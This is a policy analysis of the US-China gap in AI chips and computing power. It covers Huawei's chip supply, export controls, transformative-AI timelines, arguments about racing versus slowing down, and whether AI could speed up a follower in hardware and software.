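Suppose a million AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, each produce 100 tokens a second. MiniMax reports a rate of 1,589 tokens a second per chip for its model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At that rate, the agents would need about 63,000 chips, a fifth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. American companies could run the same number of agents on a tiny part of their stock. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than all the chips ChinaTalk had counted inside China earlier in the year.

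China appears to be short of AI chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand at home. DeepSeek plans to order 160,000 Huawei chips for answering users and has no current plans to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026). The data centre that will house the chips may not begin partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

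Revenue is a rough measure of how much Chinese and American AI models are used. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This is close to China's share of computing power, but the match may be a coincidence, because Chinese companies charge much less for their models and earn some of their money indirectly, through advertising and cloud services.

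Newer chips may widen the gap with China in capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the extra growth came from newer chips with better memory and faster connections, and export controls keep most of these chips out of China.

Research also uses a lot of computing power. Amodei points out that companies own many more chips than they need for their best-known models, and use the rest to test ideas. Anthropic argues that a lead in chips therefore grows into a lead in methods, because a company with more chips can run more experiments. AI models that help with research would strengthen the effect. Hanso (2025) quotes Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND making a similar argument about the wider economy.

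The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for a shortage of chips to serve users. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies call computing power a chief constraint. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the "primary constraint" on China's progress. But if more experiments already gave American companies a large advantage, their lead in models should have grown along with their lead in chips. Raschka's figures show no such growth. Distillation could be masking the effect, since it lets a follower copy the results of experiments that it lacked the chips to run.

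### Whether the decisive years come early or late

The value of a temporary lead in chips depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform economies and armies. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. If China could not get them, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They could use it to build still better AI, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one. If China did get the chips, both China and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses and drawing on its larger industrial base. Amodei concluded that well-enforced export controls were the only way to keep China from getting the chips.

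Neither of his alternatives matches the situation in 2026. China has millions of AI chips, counting H20s and Ascends, but most are weak. The United States has several times as much computing power, yet Chinese models are still close behind.

Anthropic's *2028* repeats the argument with a later date. It expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks the United States could secure a 12-to-24-month lead in models by stopping smuggling, remote access and distillation. It cites an estimate that the United States would then have 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses the same short horizon to argue against selling H200s to China, saying three million of them would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

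Critics of the controls give more weight to their later effects. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said American export policy had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware, and that giving up a market the size of China made no strategic sense. He has called DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America. Nvidia lost sales because of the controls, so he was not neutral. His argument does not assume a particular date for transformative AI, but it is stronger if that date is later, because China would have longer to build its own industry.

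A simple calculation shows why. Suppose controls cut a country's computing power to a third of what it would otherwise have been, but its chip industry responds so strongly that its computing power then grows faster than it would have without controls. The time until it has caught up with where it would have been is:

years = ln(3) / ln(1 + extra growth)

If the controls make the country's growth 10% a year faster, it takes 11.5 years to reach the position it would have held without them. If growth is 20% faster, it takes 6 years. The country is weaker because of the controls until that point and stronger afterwards. In both cases, the controls would have worked if transformative AI arrived in three years and backfired if it arrived in 15.

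Nobody knows the extra growth rate, and it could be zero. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's effort to build its own chip industry will threaten the American and allied lead. Huawei's total computing output is also growing more slowly than Nvidia's in 2026. The strongest reason to worry about a longer period is that China could have large-scale EUV production by the mid-2030s. If the contest is decided in 2041, a chip shortage in 2027 would matter little.

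Other strengths may also matter more over a longer period. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare China with a group of advanced democracies, which they call the G7+. They judge the G7+ dominant in chips and cloud computing, and the two sides equal in AI models. China leads in energy and dominates critical raw materials and connected devices. Cheap electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips today, but it would become a bigger advantage if China could make enough chips.

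### A lead as a reason to race or to slow down

Seeking a large lead may itself be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. He also asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination, and why Americans would keep control of an AI powerful enough to make every other source of strength irrelevant. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks presenting AI as a struggle against an adversary makes good outcomes less likely.

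Anthropic also considers a close race dangerous, because companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. But it concludes the opposite, that a large American lead would relieve the pressure and give China more reason to cooperate on safety. Whether a lead has these effects depends on how each side behaves. The leader could use its extra time for testing or keep going at full speed. China could respond to falling behind by cooperating, spending more or taking greater risks.

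In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argues that companies must use some of the American lead to improve AI more slowly, so that work on its risks can keep up. If that lead were only the three months between models, even a short pause could use it up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the real advantage is about nine times as much computing power. The United States would keep that advantage during a slowdown, and it becomes more valuable as AI takes over more research and other work.

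Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips when the United States cannot. The objection has some merit. According to Epoch AI, five American companies together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, an average of 14% each, which is only 1.4 times China's share of about 10%. But China's chips are also spread across dozens of developers, and many are being used to serve users, so pooling them would be disruptive. Parrack also discusses the risk that export controls fail during a slowdown. A country that relies on its lead in chips to make slowing down safe has more to lose if those chips reach its rival.

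### Can AI speed up the follower?

AI could shorten hardware leads if it made chip design, software or toolmaking much faster. The clearest measured gain is in software. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used its Mythos Preview model to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Huawei's CANN software also needs debugging, so followers may gain most from AI in software. But Firefox is a mature, well-documented web browser, and fixing its bugs is different from writing fast code for an unfamiliar chip.

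Physical work limits how much AI can speed up hardware development. If AI halved an 18-month design phase for an Ascend chip, and SMIC still took eight months to make it, the total would fall from 26 months to 17. Faster design would not improve SMIC's machines or yield, or relieve the shortage of HBM. An EUV light source has to run for months before engineers know whether it is reliable, however quickly they designed it.

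The leader can use the same tools, often gets them earlier, and has more chips to run them on. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If companies limit early access to their strongest models in this way, AI will speed up the leader's engineers first.
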